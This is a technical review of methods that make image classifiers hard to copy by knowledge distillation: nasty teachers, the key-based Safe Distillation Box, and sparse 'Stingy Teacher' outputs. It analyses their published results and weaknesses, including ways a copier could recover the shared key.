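# Distillation-resistant classifiers after the nasty teacher: keys, sparse outputs and minimized conditional mutual information

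## Distillation, soft labels and the first teachers trained to resist copying

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In classification, both are neural networks that take an input, usually a photograph, and return a probability for every class on a fixed list. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the technique its name and usual form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. The purpose was to compress a very large network, or an average over many networks, which is accurate but takes a lot of computation to run for many users, into a small student that keeps most of the accuracy.

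Anyone who can submit inputs to a teacher and read its output probabilities can distill it, including a competitor. In 2021, researchers began training classifiers intended to predict accurately but be poor teachers. The information that their outputs must leave out depends on what a student learns from the probabilities.

### What the small probabilities contain

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

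p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which equals 1 in ordinary use. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it. The full vector of probabilities for one input is its soft label, and the most probable class is its hard label.

A well-trained classifier puts nearly all the probability on one class, but Hinton and colleagues argued that the small probabilities it gives the other classes also carry information. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is many times larger than its chance of being mistaken for a carrot. The label "BMW" doesn't contain this information. The small probabilities also vary between inputs of the same class. One handwritten 2 may get a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while another 2 gets the reverse. Both have the same label, so only the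 ratios between the very small probabilities show which of them looks like a 3.

Probabilities that small barely affect training, which is why distillation uses a temperature. If the classifier is almost certain that the image is a 2, setting T = 20 changes the relative weights of the three digits from 1, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ to roughly 1, 0.50 and 0.35, and the student can learn from the difference.

The student usually trains on the true labels and the teacher's probabilities together. The standard loss, which Zheng and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*, write out and which work as recent as *Temperature-Adaptive Transformed Teacher Matching* (2026) still takes as its starting point, is

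L = (1 − λ) H(y, q) + λ T² KL(p_T ‖ q_T)

Here y is the true label, q is the student's output, and p_T and q_T are the outputs of teacher and student at temperature T. The first term is the cross-entropy, which for a single true class is −ln of the probability that the student gives to that class. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i), which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when the student puts little probability where the teacher puts much. The weight λ sets the balance between the terms, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with most of the weight on the teacher term. The gradients of the second term shrink as 1/T², so the factor T² keeps changes of temperature from also shifting that balance.

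Their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show how much soft labels help a student. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on labels alone, without any regularization, made 146. When the same small network also had to match the large network's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images, so it could learn about that digit only from the probabilities the teacher assigned to 3 on images of other digits. The student still misclassified only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and only 14 after the researchers adjusted a single parameter, the bias of that class. They tuned the adjustment on the test set itself, so the last figure is somewhat flattering. The result is worrying for anyone trying to prevent copying, because soft labels taught the student to recognize most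 examples of a class that its data did not contain.

### Temperature without the logits

A service that publishes probabilities does not usually publish logits, but a copier can still change the temperature. Zheng and Yang showed that dividing the logits by T before the softmax gives the same result as raising the published probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1, an operation they call the power transform. If p_i = exp(z_i) / S, where S is the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes, then p_i to the power γ is exp(γ z_i) / S^γ. The factor S^γ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the rescaling and leaves the softmax of the logits at temperature T = 1/γ.

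A classifier with four classes might return (0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01). For T = 4, the copier takes the fourth root of each number, which gives about 0.974, 0.495, 0.416 and 0.316. It then divides each root by their sum, 2.20, to get roughly (0.44, 0.22, 0.19, 0.14). The order of the classes is unchanged, but the three wrong classes now hold more than half of the probability, up from a tenth.

So withholding the logits protects very little, and a defense that works only at T = 1 fails because the copier can choose another temperature. The power transform has two limits that matter for the later designs. Any positive power leaves a probability of exactly zero at zero, and two inputs with identical probability vectors still have identical vectors afterwards.

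The distillation methods available to a copier have also improved since 2015. Zheng and Yang found that softening only the teacher's output, and leaving the student's at T = 1, produces better students than the standard loss. When they also weighted the inputs, an 18-layer ResNet student reached 72.19% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### The baseline a copying student has to beat

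A student may improve for a dull reason: soft targets of almost any kind discourage overconfidence and can help a network generalize. Label smoothing gets this benefit without a teacher. It mixes the true label with the uniform distribution u over all classes:

L = (1 − ε) H(y, q) + ε H(u, q)

With 100 classes and ε = 0.1, label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to 0.901 and gives each of the other 99 classes 0.001. Zheng and Yang note that replacing the uniform distribution u with the teacher's output gives a loss equivalent to the distillation loss at T = 1. At that temperature, the teacher only adds a better division of ε, which varies by class and input, whereas label smoothing divides it evenly.

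This makes the label-smoothed student the right point of comparison. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, put it plainly: distillation is useful only if the student gains more from it than from label smoothing, which is simpler and needs no teacher. (Yang and Ye turned the comparison into a formal definition of a distillable teacher in 2024.)

The same paper unintentionally suggests a way to make teachers harder to copy. Müller and colleagues trained one MNIST teacher with dropout, a common regularizer, and another with label smoothing instead. The second teacher had a slightly lower error (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a clearly higher one (0.91% against 0.74%). The researchers attribute this to label smoothing pulling the training examples of a class into a tight cluster, all about equally far from every other class, which erases the information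 about which 2 resembles a 3. How general the effect is remains disputed. Shen and colleagues claimed in 2021 that label smoothing does not impair students, because the benefits of such a teacher outweigh the lost information, and *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) addressed the contradiction between the two positions.

### Calibration

Many users of a classifier care about its confidence as well as its answer. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it, one sorts n predictions into M bins B_m of equal width by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin,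 and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were badly overconfident, though *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families are both accurate and well calibrated. Overconfidence is often easy to correct. Müller and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.150 for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Scaling with a temperature of 1.9 lowered the error to 0.021, and training with label smoothing instead lowered it to 0.024.

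Any defense that reshapes probabilities may make them less reliable for honest users. ECE can detect only some of this damage because it measures only the calibration of the top probability, so a teacher could scramble all the others without changing its score.

### What the copier has and lacks

The literature on these defenses mostly assumes a copier who can see the teacher's probabilities for any input but not its weights or internal activations. In most experiments, the copier also has the labelled data the teacher was trained on. This is an odd combination, and much of the wider work on model stealing assumes a different kind of copier.

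In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), the attacker has only unlabelled images and uses the victim as an oracle to label them. The victim had trained on a billion proprietary images, and the attack counts as a success if the stolen model outperforms one trained directly on the true ImageNet labels. *Dataset Inference* (2021) separates attackers by whether they have the private training data, the complete model, or only query access. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues found that access to data from the victim's distribution affects an attack's success more than other factors, including the choice of queries.

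Giving the copier the labeled training set helps the attacker, but in one respect it also makes the test easier for the defense. A copier with labels can train a decent model without the teacher, so the defense only has to protect the few points of accuracy that distillation adds. A copier without labels gains far more from the teacher, and much of that gain can come from the top prediction. A defense that keeps the top prediction correct for paying customers also gives it to this copier.

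### The nasty teacher

The first classifier trained specifically to resist distillation came from Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, who called it a nasty teacher. Their method starts with a normally trained network, whose weights stay fixed. A second network, usually of the same architecture, then trains on the objective

H(y, p) − ω τ² KL(p_τ ‖ a_τ)

where p is the output of the new network, a is the output of the normal one, and the subscript τ marks outputs at temperature τ. The first term keeps the answers right. The minus sign in front of the second rewards the new network for moving its probabilities as far as it can from the normal ones. The weight ω is small, between 0.004 and 0.01 in the main experiments, and a larger value makes the teacher more harmful to students at a higher cost in accuracy. The resulting soft labels have several peaks where a normal network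 has one. A nasty teacher may give high scores to "bird" and "dog" for the same picture, and a student that matches them learns a resemblance that does not exist.

Several nasty teachers lost more than one percentage point of accuracy, although Ma and colleagues claim in their introduction that the loss is less than 1%. The worst case, a ResNeXt-29 on the Tiny-ImageNet photographs, fell from 62.81% to 60.21%. In their main tests, every student taught by a nasty teacher ended below the accuracy it reached without a teacher. Students also did worse with a nasty teacher than with a normal one when Ma and colleagues varied the temperature, the weight on the teacher's term and the share of training data available to the copier. These experiments all kept the standard loss, and none tested a copier who suspects the teacher and changes the training method in response.

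Kundu, Sun and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation* (2021), changed how the student trains and recovered much of the accuracy lost to nasty teachers, with gains of up to about 59.5 percentage points. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, in *Distilling the Undistillable* (2022), reported gains of up to 68.63% with other methods. The gains were largest where the ordinary student's accuracy had collapsed almost completely, and a student that only recovers the accuracy it would have reached without a teacher has not yet successfully copied one. Still, the defense depended on the student learning from the teacher's misleading outputs, and a copier with the true labels can use those instead.

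Later designs restricted access to useful soft labels or reduced the information in them. A nasty teacher blocks distillation by everyone, including users the owner would allow to distill it. In *Safe Distillation Box*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2021) instead give authorized users a key, a secret random image that they blend into their inputs to obtain useful soft labels. In *Sparse Logits Suffice to Fail Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022) take an ordinary trained network, keep the scores of its few top classes and set the rest to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. Most recently, in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) train the teacher to give all inputs of a class nearly the same probabilities, close to the bare label, so a student that already has the labels learns little more from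 them.

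## The Safe Distillation Box: a teacher that teaches only students with a key (2021–2022)

A company that sells access to a classifier may want some of its customers to distill it. A phone manufacturer might pay for the right to train a small student that runs on its handsets, while other customers pay only for predictions. A nasty teacher cannot serve both kinds of customer. In December 2021, Ye and colleagues proposed a method that can, the Safe Distillation Box, and the final paper appeared in 2022 at AAAI, a large AI conference. The method starts from a trained classifier and produces a protected one with the same architecture. The protected classifier gives every user accurate predictions, but only users with a secret key get soft labels that are useful for training a student.

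Ye and colleagues set five goals for the design. Fidelity means the protected network predicts as well as the original for all users. Effectiveness means distillation fails without the key and works better than usual with it. Uniqueness means an attacker cannot learn the key from the training data or the network, or find a second key that works. Robustness means the protection survives various attacks, and user-friendliness means key holders can distill without much extra work or computation. The experiments examine fidelity and effectiveness in some detail but barely examine uniqueness, although the scheme depends on the key staying secret.

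### A key made of noise

The key κ is an image of random colored noise, the same size as the classifier's inputs. In the experiments, the inputs are photographs of 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so the key consists of 3,072 numbers. A key holder blends it into an image x by a weighted sum, pixel by pixel:

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)κ

Ye and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which makes the keyed image x̃ half photograph and half noise. If a color value is 200 in the photograph and 40 in the key, it becomes 120 in the keyed image.

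An authorized student trains on the usual mix of true labels and teacher outputs, but the student receives the plain image while the teacher receives the keyed one. The student therefore learns to match the teacher's keyed outputs from plain images and does not need the key after training. An unauthorized student has only the teacher's outputs for plain images.

An ordinary classifier is much less accurate on keyed images than on plain ones. A normally trained 18-layer ResNet correctly classifies 78.24% of plain CIFAR-100 test images but only 19.69% of keyed ones. On CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs in 10 classes, its accuracy drops from 95.05% to 43.94%. The protected network has to learn to classify both kinds of image and give them different soft labels.

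### One network, two kinds of soft label

The training loss combines classification, disturbance and preservation terms. In the formulas below, a is the output of the original network and p is the output of the protected one. D is the KL divergence between two outputs, and the subscript τ marks outputs at a raised temperature (4 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100).

The classification loss is the cross-entropy with the true label y on both versions of each image:

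L_cls = H(y, p(x)) + H(y, p(x̃))

Training on this loss alone gives a network that recognizes keyed images but does not protect against copying, because its outputs on plain images remain informative. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work as proof that embedding a key does not harm performance, but in their own tables this training lowers ResNet-18's accuracy on plain CIFAR-100 images from 78.24% to 74.92%.

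The disturbance loss corrupts the soft labels for plain images:

L_dis = −ω D(a_τ(x), p_τ(x)) + ω D(p(x̃), p(x))

The term with the minus sign comes from the nasty teacher and pushes the protected network's plain outputs away from those of the original network. The other term keeps the plain output close to the protected network's own output for the keyed image, to preserve the prediction. The two terms conflict because the preservation loss ties the keyed output to the original network. They can still be used together because they apply at different temperatures.

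Suppose that the keyed output for a photograph of a cat is 0.9989 for cat, 0.001 for dog and 0.0001 for truck, and that the plain output swaps the values for dog and truck. The divergence between the two outputs is about 0.002 at temperature 1 and about 0.035 at temperature 4, roughly seventeen times as large. Training can therefore scramble the small probabilities, which matter at the temperatures students normally use, while adding very little to the term that preserves the prediction. The scrambling may also have very little effect on a student that distills at temperature 1.

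The preservation loss acts on keyed images and has two components. One is the squared distance between the protected network's softened output for the keyed image and the original network's softened output for the plain image:

L_main = ‖p_τ(x̃) − a_τ(x)‖²

This hands the original network's soft labels to key holders. The other component, the augmentation loss, is supposed to make those labels better than the original's. It brings in r, the output of a randomly initialized network, and compares outputs at a very high temperature s:

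L_aug = −D(a_s(x), p_s(x̃)) + D(r_s(x), p_s(x̃))

Ye and colleagues describe this as a search for new knowledge. The term with the minus sign pushes the keyed output away from what the original network already knows, and the other keeps the search within bounds. It is not obvious why a network with random weights should know anything useful, and a little algebra suggests a plainer account. As s grows, the authors show, the two divergences turn into squared distances between logits, −½‖z_a − z_p‖² + ½‖z_r − z_p‖². When one expands the squares, the terms in ‖z_p‖² cancel and leave

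(z_a − z_r) · z_p + constant

Minimizing this lowers the protected network's logit wherever the original network's logit exceeds the random network's. The original network gives the true class a very high logit and the random one does not, so the loss mainly lowers the top class and raises the rest, which flattens the keyed soft labels. The sample outputs that Ye and colleagues plot fit this reading, since the keyed soft labels are smoother than a normal network's, while the plain ones give a high score to an unrelated class.

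The augmentation loss seems to do slightly more than flatten the teacher's output, which any student can do by raising the temperature. When Ye and colleagues tested four temperatures on CIFAR-10, a small student of a normal teacher reached at most 87.71% accuracy, while the student with the key reached 88.45%.

### A backdoor installed by the owner

Ye and colleagues say backdoor attacks inspired the Safe Distillation Box. In such an attack, someone tampers with a network's training so that it behaves normally until an input contains a secret pattern, the trigger, and then predicts whatever the attacker chose. Ye and colleagues compare their key to a trigger, but here the network's owner plants the hidden behavior. The key keeps the predicted class the same but replaces the small probabilities given to the other classes.

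The key resembles a backdoor trigger but is harder to keep secret, because the owner of a protected teacher has to give it to every customer who wants to distill, while a backdoor attacker can keep the trigger private. Research on detecting backdoors can also help people break the protection. The Safe Distillation Box paper cites Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for identifying backdoors, but does not report trying it on the key.

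### Results on CIFAR-100

Ye and colleagues trained students with and without the key and compared them with students of a normal teacher, students of a nasty teacher and students trained only on the labels. MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 are compact networks, the kind of student distillation was meant for. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Source of the student's training signal | Teacher | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | ResNet-18 |
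|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | – | 68.92 | 71.26 | 78.24 |
| Normal ResNet-18 | 78.24 | 72.67 | 74.39 | 79.24 |
| Nasty ResNet-18 | 77.76 | 2.58 | 65.42 | 73.64 |
| Protected ResNet-18, no key | 77.30 | 60.83 | 64.15 | 75.75 |
| Protected ResNet-18, key | 74.43 | 73.68 | 74.88 | 79.86 |
| Normal ResNet-50 | 77.75 | 72.23 | 74.29 | 79.57 |
| Nasty ResNet-50 | 76.88 | 3.60 | 64.93 | 74.68 |
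| Protected ResNet-50, no key | 76.98 | 61.63 | 70.34 | 75.68 |
| Protected ResNet-50, key | 75.24 | 73.50 | 74.77 | 80.22 |

The MobileNetV2 student scores 68.92% when trained alone. When distilled from the ResNet-18 teacher, it scores 60.83% without the key, about eight points lower, and 73.68% with it, almost five points higher. The gap is much narrower for some other pairs. For example, a ShuffleNetV2 student of the protected ResNet-50 loses less than a point without the key.

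The protected ResNet-18 keeps its accuracy reasonably well. It loses about one point on plain images (the table prints 0.96, though the accuracies it lists differ by 0.94) and 3.81 points on keyed images. Ye and colleagues' claim that the drop stays below 1% is therefore true only of plain images, but this hardly matters to a key holder, who can send plain images for predictions and keyed ones for distillation. The keyed outputs produce better students despite being less accurate, and Ye and colleagues remark that the more accurate network is not always the better teacher. They report only accuracy, so a customer without the key cannot tell from the paper how far to trust the probabilities.

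The damage to unauthorized students looks mild next to the nasty teacher's, which reduces the same MobileNetV2 student to 2.58% accuracy. The nasty teacher does more harm in eight of the paper's ten teacher-student pairings across both datasets. This is probably partly because the term that ties the plain output to the keyed one limits how far the plain soft labels can deviate.

For a copier who has the labels, though, 2.58% and 60.83% are equally useless, because training on the labels alone gives 68.92%. The lock can withhold only the gain from a normal ResNet-18 teacher, which is 3.75 points for MobileNetV2, 3.13 for ShuffleNetV2 and 1.00 for a ResNet-18 student. Its value against such a copier therefore depends on whether a more careful student can still gain those points.

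### Results on CIFAR-10

Even small networks do well on CIFAR-10 without a teacher, so there is less benefit to withhold. The students are a plain convolutional network (CNN), two small ResNets and a network with the teacher's architecture. The figures come from Ye and colleagues' conference version.

| Source of the student's training signal | Teacher | CNN | ResNetC-20 | ResNetC-32 | ResNet-18 |
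|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | – | 86.57 | 92.28 | 93.04 | 95.05 |
| Normal ResNet-18 | 95.05 | 88.06 | 92.09 | 92.84 | 95.41 |
| Nasty ResNet-18 | 94.66 | 83.38 | 88.65 | 90.76 | 94.07 |
| Protected ResNet-18, no key | 94.30 | 85.15 | 90.69 | 91.22 | 92.91 |
| Protected ResNet-18, key | 93.35 | 88.45 | 92.80 | 93.11 | 95.50 |

Without the key, all four students score below their own baselines, by 1.42 to 2.14 points. The preprint differs in one cell, where Ye and colleagues give the keyless ResNetC-32 student 93.22%. That is 0.18 points above training alone and would mean the lock had failed for that student. The conference version gives 91.22%, a loss of 1.82 points. In both versions the printed difference matches the accuracy, so the change looks deliberate, and the later figure is the one to use.

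The two small ResNets score about 0.2 points lower when distilled from a normal teacher than when trained on labels alone. Someone using either network to copy a teacher therefore loses no accuracy when the Safe Distillation Box blocks distillation.

Differences of about half a point in these results may be chance. The tables show no spread over repeated runs, but some combinations appear more than once with different results. A ResNetC-20 student of a normal ResNet-18 scores 92.09% in the main comparison and 92.62% in the test of the augmentation loss. The CNN student of a normal teacher scores 88.06% in one place and 87.71% in another, apparently at the same temperature. The benefit of the key over a normal teacher is often similarly small, ranging from 0.09 points for the ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 to 1.27 for MobileNetV2 under the ResNet-50. It is probably real, however, because it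 is positive in all ten pairings.

### What each part contributes

Ye and colleagues also removed the parts of the method one at a time, using the CIFAR-10 teacher and the CNN student.

| Version | Teacher, plain images | Teacher, keyed images | Student without key | Student with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.30 | 93.35 | 85.15 | 88.45 |
| No disturbance | 93.49 | 92.83 | 87.21 | 89.18 |
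| No preservation or augmentation | 93.96 | 92.04 | 83.01 | 84.55 |
| No key | 94.28 | – | 89.22 | – |

The preprint reports 97.21% accuracy for the keyless student in the version without disturbance. This must be a misprint, because it is higher than any teacher's accuracy in the paper and about ten points above comparable students. Ye and colleagues corrected it to 87.21% in the conference version.

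Without the disturbance loss, a student without the key scores above the 86.57% it reaches when trained alone. Without the preservation and augmentation losses, even a student with the key does worse than one trained alone. Ye and colleagues also credit the preservation loss with reducing what students can learn from the teacher's outputs without the key. In their results, however, the keyless student scores 83.01% without that loss and 85.15% with it, so preserving the teacher's value for key holders weakens the defense against everyone else.

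Requiring a key slightly hurts even the students that have it. A teacher trained with the augmentation loss but no key, which anyone could copy, brings the same student to 89.22%, compared with 88.45% for a student with the key under the full method.

Combining the nasty teacher's loss on plain images with ordinary classification on keyed ones is simpler but achieves neither aim. On CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-18 teacher, MobileNetV2 reaches 68.12% accuracy without the key and 68.89% with it, both close to the 68.92% it reaches when trained alone. Key holders get useful soft labels only if the training explicitly preserves them.

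### Four temperatures and three wrong keys

The evidence for robustness comes from two short experiments on CIFAR-10, both with the CNN student, judging by the baselines. In one, Ye and colleagues varied the student's temperature.

| Student's temperature | Protected teacher, no key | Protected teacher, key | Normal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.20 | 87.25 | 87.25 |
| 4 | 85.15 | 88.45 | 87.71 |
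| 8 | 85.72 | 88.11 | 87.48 |
| 16 | 86.25 | 88.39 | 87.59 |

The table does not support the conclusion in "Safe Distillation Box" that performance remains stable and the method is robust. The keyless student does worst at T = 4, the temperature used in the disturbance loss, and recovers at higher and lower temperatures. At T = 16 it is within about 0.3 points of the 86.57% it reaches when trained alone. At T = 1 it scores 87.20%, which is above that baseline and nearly the same as the key holder and the student of a normal teacher.

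So a copier can remove the damage by changing the temperature, and one with some labeled images to test on would quickly find the right value. Two things probably explain the result at T = 1. The disturbance loss includes a term that keeps plain and keyed outputs similar at that temperature, and the wrong classes get so little probability that corrupting it barely changes the output. In *ADS-C*, a later defense for classifiers, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) measured the total probability that their CIFAR-10 teacher, a 56-layer ResNet, gives to the wrong classes, and found a median of 8 × 10⁻⁷.

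The recovery at high temperatures probably has a different cause. Raising the temperature pushes all of the teacher's outputs, including misleading ones, toward the uniform distribution. In their 2025 work on undistillable classifiers, Ye, Hamidi and Yang cite a proof that distillation reduces to label smoothing as the temperature goes to infinity. A student trained near that limit learns little from the teacher, whether helpful or harmful.

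None of this shows that the copier gained much. The advantage of 0.63 points at T = 1 is not far above the apparent noise between runs, and Ye and colleagues compared their students only with plain training. Label smoothing might have given the same improvement without a teacher. The copier does escape the penalty, but it still lacks the better soft labels, which are worth 1.25 points to the key holder at T = 4. The paper has no such test on CIFAR-100, where the stakes are higher and the disturbance loss uses temperature 20, so a copier there might recover more or less.

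In the other experiment, Ye and colleagues used three random noise images as false keys. The students reached 85.24%, 83.57% and 85.72%, all lower than a student trained without the teacher. The table gives 87.25% for the correct key, which matches the result at T = 1 rather than the 88.45% in the main comparison, so the temperature used in this experiment is unclear. If it was 1, an unauthorized student would have scored higher with no key than with one of these false keys.

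Three random guesses are also very weak evidence that a key with 3,072 numbers would stay secret, because no serious attacker would guess blindly. An attacker could instead improve a guess step by step if partly correct keys partly worked, but the experiment didn't test any partly correct keys.

### How a copier might get the key

The easiest way to get the key is from someone who has it. Each protected teacher has a single key, which all authorized customers share. If one of them leaks it, anyone can use it to distill the teacher, and the owner cannot tell who leaked it. To replace the key, the owner must retrain the network, because the response to that particular noise image is built into the weights, and then send the new key to all honest customers.

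*Turn Passive to Active* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods that restrict a model to authorized users, discusses such collusion between authorized and unauthorized users as a general threat to these methods. It also describes an attack well suited to the Safe Distillation Box, which the survey does not cover. An attacker who obtains one clean image and its keyed version subtracts the clean image from the keyed one and adds the difference to new images. The attack failed against the scheme discussed in the survey because that scheme generates a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image does not work on another.

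The key of the Safe Distillation Box is the same for every image. At λ = 0.5, the attacker only has to compute

κ = 2x̃ − x

In the earlier example, a color value of 200 became 120 in the keyed image, so the value in the key is 2 · 120 − 200 = 40. Repeating this calculation for every color value in one pair of original and keyed images recovers the whole key, apart from rounding errors.

An attacker doesn't even need the pair if they can collect enough keyed images, for example by intercepting a customer's queries. The average of many keyed images is half the average photograph plus half the key. An attacker with data from the same source knows the average photograph and can solve for the key. With 10,000 intercepted images, the typical error in each color value of the recovered key is about a hundredth of that value's normal variation between photographs. Encrypting the connection would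 stop an eavesdropper, but not an employee or contractor of an authorized customer.

An attacker with neither keyed images nor a cooperating customer would have to estimate the key through queries. Accuracy could guide the search, because the network classifies CIFAR-10 images with the right key at 93.35% accuracy and was not trained on other noise images. An attacker with labeled photographs could blend in a candidate key, measure the accuracy, adjust the candidate and repeat. The goal of uniqueness raises the question of whether this would succeed within a realistic number of queries, which remains open.

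If an authorized customer distills a student and offers it to the public, anyone can distill that student without a key, because it is an ordinary classifier with ordinary soft labels. The owner's contract might forbid this, but the design doesn't prevent it.

### Students that expect misleading soft labels

A copier can also ignore the key and try to learn more from the plain outputs. The teacher is trained to corrupt these outputs with a modified form of the nasty teacher's objective, so the training methods that Kundu and colleagues and Jandial and colleagues used to recover accuracy from nasty teachers might also work here. Ye and colleagues tested only the standard loss. Their method may be somewhat harder to beat, because it limits the distortion and so leaves a less obvious outlier for a student to filter out, but this is a guess that still needs testing.

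A copier could also try to learn how to undo the distortion. Everything about the method is public except the key, so a copier with data could train a protected network with their own key, record its keyed and plain outputs for the same images, and fit a model that turns corrupted soft labels into useful ones. Ullah and Khojasteh point out that defenses that change the probabilities by a fixed function of the input are vulnerable to this kind of learned recovery, and a protected teacher always gives the same output for the same plain image. However, the disturbance loss only pushes soft labels far from the normal ones, in any direction. Two networks trained this way may therefore distort the same image differently, and a correction learned on one might be useless on the other.

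Ye and colleagues also did not test a copier without labels, as all of their students had the true ones. Such a copier can most simply discard the small probabilities and train on the top prediction, which the protected teacher gets right on 94.30% of plain CIFAR-10 images. The key of the Safe Distillation Box does not prevent this. Ullah and Khojasteh measured the benefit of this strategy against their own defense, which also leaves the top prediction intact. Students trained on their defended soft labels ended 17.1 and 29.7 points below students trained on only the predicted class.

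### Later uses of keys

Most work on keys before and after 2021 locks the prediction itself rather than the ability to distill the model. Xue and colleagues list 17 such schemes in their survey. In a typical one, an unauthorized user who runs the model gets wrong answers. This suits an owner who fears that someone will steal the whole network, but not one who sells predictions to the public and wants to restrict only distillation. A scheme in the list by Luo and colleagues comes a little closer. It perturbs a model's outputs by different amounts depending on the user's level of access, but it still controls access by varying the quality of the model's service.

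Some of these schemes use keys that resemble the Safe Distillation Box's. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (2024), another survey, describes SecureNet, which can overlay a noise image on the input as an invisible key and predicts poorly without it. The survey notes that added noise tends to lower classification accuracy, which is consistent with the Safe Distillation Box's drop in accuracy on keyed images. It also notes that schemes that apply the same transformation for all users are weak against collusion.

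Newer designs handle shared keys more carefully. *IDEA* (2024) uses steganography to hide a separate key for each user in the input image, and the owner keeps a private decoder that can trace an image back to its user. Images with a missing or invalid key get degraded predictions. In *ModelLock* (2024), the owner fine-tunes a model on private data so that it performs badly unless the user supplies the correct key. Individual keys would improve the Safe Distillation Box by letting the owner identify a leak. But the network would then have to preserve good soft labels under many noise images, and it already loses 1.70 to 3.81 points of accuracy on keyed inputs with one key.

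*DistilLock* (Mohanty, Kang and colleagues, 2025) addresses authorized distillation for language models. It is designed to let a data owner distill a proprietary model on a local device without gaining access to the model. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of the processor, whereas the Safe Distillation Box relies on a key in the input.

*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) uses a key to detect distillation rather than to permit it. The owner embeds a mark in the teacher's outputs that distilled students inherit, then uses the key to check a suspect model for the mark. The owner never shares the key, so customers cannot leak it, but the method only identifies copies after they are made. It also does not cover copiers who see only the predicted class or the top few scores.

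As of October 2026, there seems to be no independent test of the Safe Distillation Box, and no later scheme that locks only a classifier's soft labels and leaves its predictions open to all. Neither survey includes the box in its overview of existing methods. Ye, Hamidi and Yang found the defenses they tested in 2025 to be distillable, but their review of related work names none that uses a key. Xue and colleagues observed in 2023 that research on attacks against key-based protection was still largely missing, and it is still missing for this design.

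## Sparse and reshaped outputs (2022–2024)

A key lets an owner choose who may distill a classifier, but an owner who wants to stop everyone can use a much simpler method and return fewer scores. Ma, Huang and colleagues proposed this at an ICLR workshop in 2022 under the name Stingy Teacher. It works on any trained network without retraining. For each input, the softmax runs over only the N largest logits, and every other class gets a probability of zero. The top prediction never changes, so the protected teacher is exactly as accurate as the original, but users who need the small probabilities lose them.

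The idea of making outputs sparse came from trying to explain why students that copy a nasty teacher do badly even though its top prediction is usually right. Ma and colleagues observed that nasty teachers tend to produce sparse and noisy logits, and they attribute the harm to the sparsity. If so, the owner could delete most of an ordinary network's scores instead of training a network to give misleading ones.

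### What truncation does to the student's loss

Let M be the set of N classes that the teacher keeps. At temperature T, the truncated soft label is

p̃_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_{j∈M} exp(z_j / T)

for the classes in M, and 0 for all others. A class with a target of zero adds nothing to the KL divergence, so the standard distillation loss becomes

L = (1 − λ) H(y, q) + λ T² Σ_{i∈M} p̃_i ln(p̃_i / q_{T,i})

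The dropped classes no longer appear in the soft-label term, but they still affect the student, because its probabilities have to sum to 1. If Q is the total probability that the student gives to the classes in M at temperature T, the sum over M equals

−ln Q + Σ_{i∈M} p̃_i ln(p̃_i / (q_{T,i} / Q))

The term −ln Q reaches zero only when the student assigns no probability to the dropped classes. The remaining sum compares the student with the teacher on the classes in M.

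The effect of keeping only the top two classes depends strongly on the temperature. For the four-class output (0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01), the result at T = 1 is about (0.94, 0.06, 0, 0), which is close to the original. At T = 4, the target is about (0.66, 0.34, 0, 0) instead of (0.44, 0.22, 0.19, 0.14). At T = 20, it is (0.53, 0.47, 0, 0) instead of (0.28, 0.25, 0.24, 0.23).

Ma and colleagues argue that a student can do worse with a truncated soft label than with a hard label, because the truncated label spreads the probability over several classes instead of identifying one. In their workshop poster, they conclude that the student cannot distinguish between the kept classes and will "undoubtedly give a wrong prediction".

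That claim is too strong. In the example, the top class still gets about twice the probability of the runner-up at T = 4. The ratio is exactly the same in the full soft label, and students learn well from full soft labels. A student that matched the truncated target perfectly would still predict the teacher's top class.

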